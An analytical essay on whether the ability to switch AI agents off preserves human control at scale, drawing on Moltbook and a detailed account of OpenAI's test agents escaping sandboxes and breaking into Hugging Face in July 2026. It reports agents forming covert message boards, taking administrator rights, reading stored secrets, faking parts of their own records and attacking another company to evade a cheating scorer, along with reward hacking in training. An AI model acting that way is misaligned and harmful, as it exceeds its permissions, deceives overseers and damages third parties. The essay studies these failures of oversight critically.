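# Whether the power to switch AI agents off still gives people control when agents run in the millions

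## The argument that people stay in charge because they can switch agents off

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Whoever starts an agent can normally switch it off. Many people conclude that humans stay in charge however many agents there are, because a human can stop any of them. Whether that follows depends on what being able to stop an agent means in practice when thousands or millions are running.

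One model can power a great many agents at the same time, and each running copy of an agent is called an instance. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent program created by Peter Steinberger. It runs on its user's own computer, where it can manage files and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). That user is the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and can normally stop it. The model usually runs on the servers of a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, known as the model provider. An operator who uses an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download and run, has no model provider.

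A stop is any measure that ends an agent's activity. The operator can kill the program, revoke its passwords, or cut its network or power, and the model's provider can block the agent's access to the model. A kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance to stop an agent quickly.

People can also supervise an agent more or less closely. With a human in the loop, the agent must wait for a person to approve an action before taking it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, so it carries on if that person is away. The off switch matters mostly in the on-the-loop arrangement, since a person in the loop can stop an agent by not approving its action.

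### Moltbook and the leash

The argument became prominent with Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched at the end of January 2026. Only AI agents may post there, while humans watch. CGTN (2026) reported that within days agents were discussing religion, their human users and ways to talk without humans observing them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

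Balaji Srinivasan, an investor and former chief technology officer of Coinbase, disagreed, arguing that AI remains on a human leash. Some of what people found on Moltbook supports him. One agent, Eudaemon_0, had alarmed onlookers by campaigning for encrypted messaging between agents that humans watching the feed couldn't read. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the agent's own human user had made the messaging app it favoured. The agents also visited the site on instruction, not out of sociability. Goldberg quotes the instruction in *The Mechanics Behind MoltBook*: if four hours or more have passed since the last check, the agent should fetch a file called heartbeat.md "and follow it". He likens this to an ordinary scheduled job on a computer.

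Axios' *No humans needed* quoted a subtler version of the argument from the product writer Aakash Gupta. He wrote that human oversight had moved up one level, "from supervising every message to supervising the connection itself". Gupta meant this as reassurance, and it fairly describes a move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop.

According to CGTN, Karpathy answered those who accused him of overstating things by pointing to the number of agents connected through one shared, persistent system, and said a network "at this scale is simply unprecedented". Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* compares the network with Smallville, a 2023 project in which researchers at Stanford and Google put 25 agents in a virtual town. Karpathy didn't think much of the content. *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him calling it "a dumpster fire"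 and reports that he advised people not to run such agents on their own computers. Even if most of the posts were junk, the way the agents were connected could still be new, since each agent was reading what thousands of others had written and could act on it.

In September Donald Trump made a version of this argument. Bev Turner of the British channel GB News asked him whether he was concerned about the future with AI. He said no; there were some negatives, but "that'll be straightened out", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump* (2026). On the possibility that AI might turn against humanity, he said that we "always have something to stop them. We'll have a little gear. Boom." Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the remark, and a Bulgarian newspaper report, Standart's *Тръмп издаде голямата "малка"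 тайна за изкуствения интелект*, links it to Turner's question. In April he had told Fox Business that there "should be" a kill switch for AI, according to Financial Express' *Donald Trump proposes a ‘kill switch’ for AI* (2026), but in September he spoke as though there would always be one.

He was also talking about a robot, a single machine with a single gear, which makes switching AI off look easier than it is. Axios objected that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull. Its article appeared after OpenAI's agents had escaped their controls and worked together to compromise the AI platform Hugging Face.

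### Who was behind the 1.5 million agents

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that Moltbook had about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents for each owner. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security firm, could count them because the site's database was exposed. While browsing as ordinary users, they took only minutes to find a database key in the code that the site sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key does no harm if the database has rules about who may see what, but Moltbook's had none, so anyone could read and change all of it.

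At first glance, this supports Srinivasan's argument. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", and someone who launches a fleet with a short piece of code can presumably shut it down with another.

The average of 88 agents per owner is probably a poor guide to the typical owner, because the site put no limit on registrations. Huamani reported that Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If that million is part of the 1.5 million, the rest come to about 29 per owner. Many of the accounts may also have done little or nothing, and nobody needs to switch off an idle account. CGTN described an early analysis that found 6,159 active agents in the first three and a half days. More than 93% of their comments received no reply, and over a third of the messages were exact duplicates of a few templates.

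The count is also weaker evidence than it seems of who could have stopped which agent. The site had no way to distinguish an agent from a person with a script. The exposed data included the tokens that proved each agent's identity, so until the hole was closed, a stranger could post as any agent on the site. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes the result as impersonation at scale and ambiguous identities. An owner's name in a table can help someone find the person to call when an agent misbehaves, but it doesn't prove that the owner was behind the misbehaviour or that stopping the owner's agent would end it.

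### The argument in its strongest form

Neither Srinivasan nor Trump explains the reasoning step by step. A strong version of the argument shouldn't depend on the agents being stupid or on Moltbook being fake. Here is one possible version.

1. Every agent needs things that people supply: a machine, electricity, a model to call, and usually passwords or keys to other services.
2. For every agent, there is at least one person or company that can withdraw something the agent needs.
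3. Withdrawal works however capable the agent is, because a program without a machine or a model does not run.
4. So an agent goes on acting only as long as people who could stop it let it go on.
5. People are in charge of whatever goes on only as long as they let it.
6. So people are in charge of AI agents, and this stays true however many agents there are, since the reasoning applies to each of them.

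This argument is stronger than its slogans make it sound. It doesn't depend on how clever agents are or how closely anyone watches them. There is also some redundancy, because the provider can still cut off access to the model while the operator is asleep. For one agent on one laptop, the argument is close to correct, at least about who can stop the agent.

A capable agent might interfere with its own shutdown, and people might not use the power they have. But even if shutdown always worked on the targeted agent and people were willing to use it, it wouldn't follow that they stay in charge. The argument assumes that people who can switch off any one agent can switch off all of them, and that the power to stop agents is also the power to direct them.

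### From each agent to all of them

"Every agent has someone who can stop it" sounds a good deal like "someone can stop every agent". Write $S(p,a)$ for "person $p$ can stop agent $a$". The premises deliver

$$\forall a\,\exists p\; S(p,a)$$

while Trump's little gear would require

$$\exists p\,\forall a\; S(p,a).$$

Inferring the second claim from the first is a mistake logicians call a quantifier shift. It is like concluding that one woman is everyone's mother because everyone has a mother.

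A defender can reply that no single person needs to be able to stop every agent, since Moltbook's 17,000 owners could together have stopped all 1.5 million. But that would require each owner to act separately, and most of them don't know each other. Suppose each owner has a 99.9% chance of hearing of the trouble and shutting down their agents within an hour, which is far too optimistic. On average, 17 owners would fail to do so, and at 88 agents each, that would leave about 1,500 agents running. If the owners act independently, the chance that all of them succeed is $0.999^{17{,}000}$, or about one in 24 million.

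How much the remaining 1,500 agents matter depends on what the agents are doing. If they are posting spam, stopping 99.9% of them is as good as stopping them all. If they can pass instructions to one another, those still running may be enough to restart the problem. Security researchers worried about this on Moltbook because of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI system inside ordinary-looking text. Roytburg noted that potentially millions of agents could pick up and act on instructions planted in a post.

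The same gap can exist for one person. An owner of 88 agents who can stop any one of them in five seconds may be unable to stop all 88 in that time. The owner can close this gap by writing a script beforehand that stops all the agents.

Some people also have power over many agents at once. Schlicht could have taken Moltbook offline, which would have ended the conversation but left the OpenClaw programs running on their owners' computers. A model provider can refuse its model to every agent that depends on it. Large numbers may even help here, because a million agents that share one supplier are easier to stop than a thousand that each have their own. But whether anyone has such power depends on how the agents are set up, and someone has to check that, because reasoning about each agent separately can't settle it.

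### Stopping and directing

If one person could stop every agent instantly, that person would hold a veto. This wouldn't let them decide what the agents do while they run, just as the power to veto bills doesn't let a president write them.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written chiefly with autonomous weapons in mind, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to explain what else control requires. They drew on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose example of a driving lesson fits the off switch fairly well. A learner steers a car to the right. Her instructor has a second set of controls and would have taken over if she had steered anywhere else, but he is content and does nothing. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that the learner guided the car, even though the instructor could have overridden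 her. An operator with an off switch is in the instructor's position, but can only stop the agent, not steer it.

Tracking is one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control. It requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation. Roughly, if those people had good reason to want something different, the system would do something different. With an off switch, the operator's reasons affect only whether the system continues or stops. On Moltbook, much of what shaped an agent's conduct between its owner's interventions came from the file it fetched every few hours and from strangers' posts. Until the site's team secured the database, anyone who found its key could also rewrite those posts, as Wiz showed by changing a live one. During that time, a person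 with the key was arguably directing the agents more than many of their owners were.

The other condition, tracing, is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Owning the system is not enough. Schlicht said that he hadn't written a single line of the site's code. Karpathy, who understands these systems about as well as anyone, wrote that he had tried the software only in an isolated environment and "even then I was scared". An owner who installed it over a weekend probably understood it less well than he did.

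On this account, an off switch that nobody uses gives people little control. A system might be under meaningful control even with nobody standing by to switch it off, if its designers had built it to respond to the right reasons and were prepared to answer for it.

The best objection is that a veto used often enough becomes a way of directing agents. An operator can stop an agent, rewrite its instructions and start it again, which is more or less how people steer a single agent. This is harder with a fleet. If 88 agents each visit Moltbook every four hours, they make 528 visits a day, and reading about each visit for one minute would take the owner almost nine hours. Few people will do that, so owners steer less as the fleet grows and are left with only the veto.

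The signs that humans were in charge on Moltbook, such as the fleets of agents that people launched by script and the agent that promoted its owner's app, were mostly signs of people telling agents what to do. They provide little evidence about whether the off switch gives people control. Agents that need fewer instructions will provide fewer signs of this kind, and the case for human control will then have to rest on the power to switch them off.

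### The four links of a stop

Four things have to happen for a stop to succeed. Someone has to notice the trouble, someone with the authority to act has to decide to do so, the stop has to reach every copy of the agent, and the activity has to end along with its effects. Those effects can outlast the program, since a payment may already have gone through or other agents may already be acting on a message. The numbered argument covers only the last two steps, and only for one agent at a time. It assumes that someone has already noticed the trouble and decided to act.

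Suppose that each link holds in 90% of incidents, a round number for illustration only. If the links are independent, all four hold in

$$0.9^4 = 0.6561$$

or about 66% of incidents. So four fairly reliable links make a stop that fails about one time in three. To bring the whole chain back up to 90%, each link would have to hold about 97.4% of the time.

In practice the links probably depend on each other. If each of the four links holds 90% of the time, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if each link fails in a different tenth of incidents, and 90% if they all fail in the same tenth.

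Links that fail together give a better average, but they are likely to fail in the largest incidents. When thousands of instances misbehave at once, the people watching have more to read, the people deciding have less time, and there are more copies to reach. A stop could work in nine small incidents and fail at every link in a tenth, large one. Its success rate would be 90%, even though it failed in the only incident where a lot depended on it. Repairing a single link may also not help. Making one link perfect raises the total from 66% to 73% if the four links fail independently, but it achieves nothing if they all fail together, because the other three are still broken.

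The links also happen in order, and a delay in one can make the next harder. If someone notices the trouble six hours late, there may be many more copies to find. The useful figure for each link is therefore how often it holds when the earlier links have held, even if they held late. If that figure is 90% for each of the four links, the whole chain holds 66% of the time, whether or not the links are independent. An operator who rehearses each link separately, under good conditions, will not learn these figures.

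## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a test of the off switch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was both the operator and the model provider, and throughout the incident it owned the machines the agents ran on. If the power to stop agents is enough to keep people in control, it should have been enough here.

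Two accounts published on 26 August trace the incident almost hour by hour. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* ends with a table of timed events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents wrote and did. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a research nonprofit, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. All times below are in UTC.

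### The chances to stop before the attack

OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from the other sandboxes and, in most cases, from the internet. Many sandboxes fetched software from one shared server, which ran a program called Artifactory. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day onwards, other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board.

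Around 26 May, 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not report any action in response.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. The responders got the diagnosis largely right. They traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that its agents were using the server as an improvised message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the run, although agents had gained administrator rights on the server the day before. OpenAI gives no reason for this advice.

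Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, and it went down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found signs that something had taken control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running early on 6 July. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that moving to the new server erased every message on the old board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

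Incident responders had identified the board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, their leaders still didn't know it existed or see why it mattered that agents were talking to each other.

By 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and at 16:01 one of them wrote the first message on a new board. The rebuilt server had been running for less than 63 hours, and for part of that time no cyber evaluations were running in which agents could misuse it.

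### Twelve hundred agents and one target

Starting on the evening of 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them joined the board that became the main one, and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. An explainer website, *The Hugging Face Incident*, gives the number of agents as 1,206, while the investigators' search for agents that had used the board returned 1,196 transcripts, so the exact number depends on how the agents are counted.

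About 700 agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined in.

The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to do as instructed, and had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. OpenAI hadn't set up any check of their transcripts for cheating, so they could have handed in those answers and passed.

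In its own report, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face interpreted the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The investigators looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%, though the investigators say the two are hard to separate and that they didn't check the classification carefully.

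The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, taken between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a passage quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 on 11 July, an average of more than five a minute. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The recovered activity spans about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

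### What ended the attack

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They think an outside process killed the runs, because they had seen no agents discussing a moment when many of their budgets would run out together, but they didn't check the ends of the transcripts to confirm this.

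It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI killed the runs to stop the attack, because OpenAI says it didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until eight days later. If a person did end them, it was probably for another reason.

The attack had already slowed considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. One agent mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

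The attack ended because agents left en masse, for unexplained reasons, and because Hugging Face deliberately cut off the agents' access to its own systems. But Hugging Face couldn't switch any of the agents off. On the same day, agents that were still running took administrator control of OpenAI's rebuilt server.

### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion from start to finish, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

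At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its internal server. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and gained full administrator rights over a cluster of OpenAI's machines. At 17:34, three minutes before the stop began, one agent completed the task OpenAI had set it.

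On 19 July nobody at OpenAI saw a link with Hugging Face. Responders found the link on 20 July, when they discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, but it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with its own break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made the matter public on 21 July.

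The rest of the shutdown took longer, even though the company doing it owned every machine involved. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed six workloads and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the main model's family was off. On 29 July, ten days after the stop began, they shut down one more version of the model, which had been running with little traffic.

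### Which links held

The table applies the four links of a stop to each occasion on which people had a chance to stop the agents.

| Occasion | Noticing | Deciding | Reaching every copy | Ending activity and effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw the board | No known decision | Nobody tried | No |
| 27 June | Responders identified the board | Staff let the run continue | Nobody tried | No |
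| 5–6 July | Responders saw the takeover, but leaders didn't know of the board | OpenAI rebuilt the server | The rebuild removed the board and shared credentials, and left the model in use | Agents were communicating again by 8 July |
| 13 July, by Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Only within its own systems | The intrusion ended, but agents kept running at OpenAI |
| 19–29 July | After an alert about OpenAI's own network | Yes, after five and a half hours | Yes, but the last version took ten days to find | The runs ended, but the stolen data had already left Hugging Face |

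The failure to notice was partly a failure to pass information on. People at OpenAI saw the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders handling the outage in July didn't know about it. OpenAI had noticed by late May if any employee's knowledge counts, but the people who could act still didn't know about the board when the evaluations restarted.

The agents could have warned people too, and some had read thousands of messages about the plans. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task, and others saw no way to report anything.

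The decision on 27 June is the clearest failure of judgement. The staff had a nearly correct description of the problem and could have ended the run, but they let it continue. OpenAI now says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. In the responders' defence, an agent that behaves strangely in a hacking test may look like it is doing its task, and they didn't know what would happen two weeks later.

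The last link failed even where the earlier ones worked. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator control. The earlier agents may well have stopped running by then. Ending their runs sooner wouldn't have helped unless someone had also removed the keys and code.

### OpenAI's account of the causes

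OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a combination of impossible tasks, models trained to keep going for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their own goals. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever correctly solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The investigators cite a higher estimate, that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

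Training had made matters worse. It rewards a model for success, and OpenAI found cases where agents earned rewards by cheating or by getting into parts of the system they weren't meant to use, which made them more likely to do it again. During one of the training runs behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but there was a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as passing each other data they shouldn't have had.

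OpenAI stresses that the test ran without the protections it gives its customers. When it reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. This is reassuring about those products, but OpenAI made the comparison itself, after the event, and knew what it was looking for. The result also offers little reassurance about internal tests, where a company may switch protections off to measure what a model can do.

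The word "outlier" also slightly understates the problem. The note of 12 May came from a different kind of task, one that needed a protein database the agent couldn't reach. OpenAI itself says that faults in its systems and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. If so, agents will keep getting impossible tasks, and some will look for a way around them.

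### Did OpenAI lack the power to stop them?

One natural reading is that OpenAI always had the power to stop the agents and lacked only knowledge and judgement. It could have ended the run on 27 June, kept evaluations off after 6 July, or shut down the agents at any moment during the attack. When responders tried to stop the runs on 19 July, they succeeded, and there is no report of an agent resisting the shutdown.

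This reading is mostly right, and it weakens the argument that people are in charge because agents keep acting only as long as people let them. On 27 June OpenAI's staff did let the run continue. But nobody at the company knew that agents were attacking Hugging Face on 11 July, so OpenAI did not let the attack happen in any sense that amounts to being in charge. For those two and a half days, the company could have switched the agents off but did not control them.

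The failed clean-up is harder to fit into this reading. OpenAI did use its power in early July, when it took down the server, revoked the credentials and erased the board, but within days agents had built another. According to OpenAI, the agents that found the new way to leave messages came from a model whose training had overlapped with the time the old board was open. Each new agent started with what training had taught the model to try, and erasing the board couldn't remove that.

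This was arguably a failure of knowledge as well. OpenAI could have withdrawn the model on 6 July, as it did on 25 July, if it had known that the model was the problem. But this means that using the off switch requires much more knowledge than it first seemed. Besides knowing that agents were misbehaving, someone had to work out that a model needed to be switched off, even though the visible failure was in a server.

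Stopping agents one at a time would not have helped much either, because the group lost very little when a single agent stopped. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the main board was running short of budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer went on to hand out hundreds of assignments. Other agents set up scripts to send information to the board after their own runs had ended, and some took risks to learn something for the rest, which ended their own runs early. Losing most of the coordinators at once probably did hurt the group a lot, since activity fell sharply afterwards, although the investigators think the lack of useful finds at Hugging Face also contributed.

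OpenAI's power to stop the agents also had practical limits. It says it is now building tools to find and halt evaluations across the whole company, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so in July. By the afternoon of 19 July, the agents had administrator rights over some of the machines that stopping them depended on, and credentials for a tool that people were using to watch them. They don't seem to have used this access to protect themselves. OpenAI might not always have had the power to stop agents with the same access and a reason to keep running.

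### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which limited their study to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They received no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. Their remit excluded the sightings in May, the events of 19 July and the quality of OpenAI's response, and they didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report. The evidence for the missed chances that matter most to the case for the off switch therefore comes largely from the company's own account. Much of that account is unflattering to OpenAI, which makes it easier to believe, though an outsider might have found more.

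The investigators also say that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions.

The investigators' transcripts cover a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they add that a more skilful fake would have been harder to spot.

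Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators noticed no lies, but they aren't confident they would have caught one. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt expects future investigations to be harder, because the models doing the reading may by then have reason to sabotage them.

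### How alarming the case is

Cotra drew the starkest conclusion. She wrote in a Substack retrospective, which Mother Jones quotes, that this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with those of six months earlier. She expected very rapid progress over the following six months and wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late.

Others put more weight on the unusual set-up. Ben Bernstein, a manager at the security firm Huntress, said researchers had essentially triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also spoke of an outlier, which fits this view, though it called the incident a "warning shot for us and the world".

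Bernstein's explanation accounts for why the agents started cheating, but not for why a company that had seen the message board in May was still running agents that used it in July.

Cotra's percentage expresses a feeling, and there is no agreed scale to check it against. Some findings in her own team's report count against it. The agents aimed almost all their deception at an automated scorer and showed only rare, weak signs of hiding from people. Many gave up their runs for the group, which is not what one would expect if each was determined to stay on. Hugging Face's lockout ended their access immediately. The team also warns that GPT-5.6 Sol may have made the agents' coordination look more impressive than it was.

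OpenAI did little to bring about this outcome, which supports her view. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards for 68 days before it began to shut them down in earnest, and by then their attack on another company had been over for almost a week. The agents were trying to get a better test score, and they had no reason to stay hidden once they had it.

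## Noticing in time when agents outnumber and outpace their overseers

The people who could have stopped OpenAI's agents in July didn't know they needed to. An off switch helps only if the people who control it know when to use it. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since they could interrupt the agent or stop a task at any point. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) quotes the announcement and responds that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

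Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a team of biologists and computer scientists who test agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. Some agents appeared to complete a task, and only a closer look showed that they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh argue that people who step in can help only if they first know what the system can and can't do, see what it is doing, and have real control over its behaviour. An off switch gives people some of that control, but it doesn't help them know what the system can do or see what it is doing.

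A careful user with a single agent can make up for this by watching it. Robotics researchers worked out some time ago how many robots one person can watch this way.

### How many agents one person can watch

Fan-out is the number of similar robots that one person can run at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in 2003, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). It depends on two quantities. Neglect time, $NT$, is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time, $IT$, is how long the person needs to deal with it once. Then

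$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{NT+IT}{IT}=\frac{NT}{IT}+1.$$

The person has time to visit $NT/IT$ other robots before the first one needs attention again, and the 1 counts the first robot.

Moltbook's average owner had 88 agents. If each agent needs one minute of attention at a time, the owner can supervise them all only if each can safely be left alone for 87 minutes, and only by checking agents constantly, without breaks. If agents can safely be left alone for at most ten minutes, the owner can supervise no more than 11.

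Researchers have measured values far below 88. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. In a search task with simulated robots, Olsen and Wood found a plateau at about eight, after which extra robots added less and less, according to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014). A search-and-rescue experiment in *Plan or not* (2014) gave a fan-out of 2.30 for robots that could plan and 1.66 for robots that couldn't. By the formula, each robot took up about 43% of its operator's time if it could plan and 60% if it couldn't. Limited human attention is part of the reason. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019) puts the number of things a person can typically take in at seven, plus or minus two.

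These figures vary with the task and the controls, and an agent of 2026 needs less guidance than a rescue robot of 2014. An operator can also send one command to many robots at once, which cuts the interaction time for each, and *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* found no plateau in some tasks. So there may be no limit to how many agents a person can give orders to, including the order to stop.

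The owner of 10,000 agents can broadcast a stop command to all of them at once, but first has to notice that it is needed. Noticing doesn't scale as easily, because each agent produces a separate record of what it has done, and the owner learns little about the others by reading one.

The usual definition of neglect time also overstates how long an agent can safely go unwatched, because it measures only performance. An agent that writes good code for six hours without help has a neglect time of six hours, yet it may need only a second to delete a database. The relevant limit for a stop is how long an agent can run before it does something irreversible, which its owner usually can't know in advance.

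One way to stay within the limits of human review is to make the agents wait for it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as its model Claude writes more of the company's code. When agents produce work faster than people can review it, keeping a human in the loop means letting unreviewed work queue up. This slows the work down, so people are constantly tempted to let some of it through unread.

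### What agents do during the delay

If the agents don't wait, they go on acting until the stop takes effect. The number of actions they take in the meantime is

$$A=r\,(t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{carry out}}),$$

where $r$ is the rate at which they act and the three times are how long people need to notice the trouble, to decide on a stop and to carry it out.

If 1,000 misbehaving agents each take 1,000 actions a day, together they take about 694 a minute. If someone notices after two hours, the company argues for half an hour, and the stop takes one minute, the agents will have taken about 105,000 actions. Noticing after one hour instead of two would prevent more than 41,000 of those. Most discussion of kill switches is about how long the stop itself takes, and cutting that from one minute to one second would prevent fewer than 700.

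Two hours is a plausible detection time. In March an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*. After OpenAI's responders received an alert on 19 July, they needed another five and a half hours to begin the stop.

The formula counts actions, not the damage they do. Damage from spam is roughly proportional to the number of actions, so a faster response always helps. When data is leaked, the first action may do nearly all the harm, in which case no human response would be fast enough.

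The formula also treats the rate as constant, which is optimistic when agents recruit each other, as they did on OpenAI's message board. If the number of agents involved doubled every 30 minutes, they would take about nine times as many actions in two and a half hours as they would at the starting rate. When agents become ten times faster, people, who aren't getting faster, have to respond ten times faster to keep the number of actions the same.

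Detection is even slower when overseers check only from time to time. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), writing mainly about the European Union's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that regulators rely on intermittent oversight, which doesn't equip them to oversee agents or intervene in what agents do. A regulator that inspects a company once a year is in effect assuming that the company's agents have a neglect time of a year.

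### More alarms than anyone can check

Software that flags suspicious actions would help people detect them sooner. But with enough agents, even software that is rarely wrong would flag more actions than people can investigate.

Take 30,000 agents at 1,000 actions a day each, and an alarm that goes off by mistake on 0.1% of harmless actions. The result is

$$30{,}000\times 1{,}000\times 0.001=30{,}000$$

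false alarms a day. At five minutes each, they need 2,500 hours of checking, which would fill an eight-hour day for more than 300 people.

If one action in a million is dangerous, there are 30 dangerous actions a day. An alarm that catches nine in ten of them adds 27 true warnings to the 30,000 false ones, so staff would have to check more than 1,100 alarms for each real one. For one alarm in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 123,000. Rare dangers always cause this problem, and AI agents contribute to it mainly by performing so many harmless actions.

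Limiting the alarm to irreversible actions would leave people far fewer to check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify almost a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. If the same share held among 30 million actions a day, people would still have 240,000 to check daily, which would take 20,000 hours at five minutes each.

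The number of agents in this example is realistic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or a little over 1,000 a day per agent.

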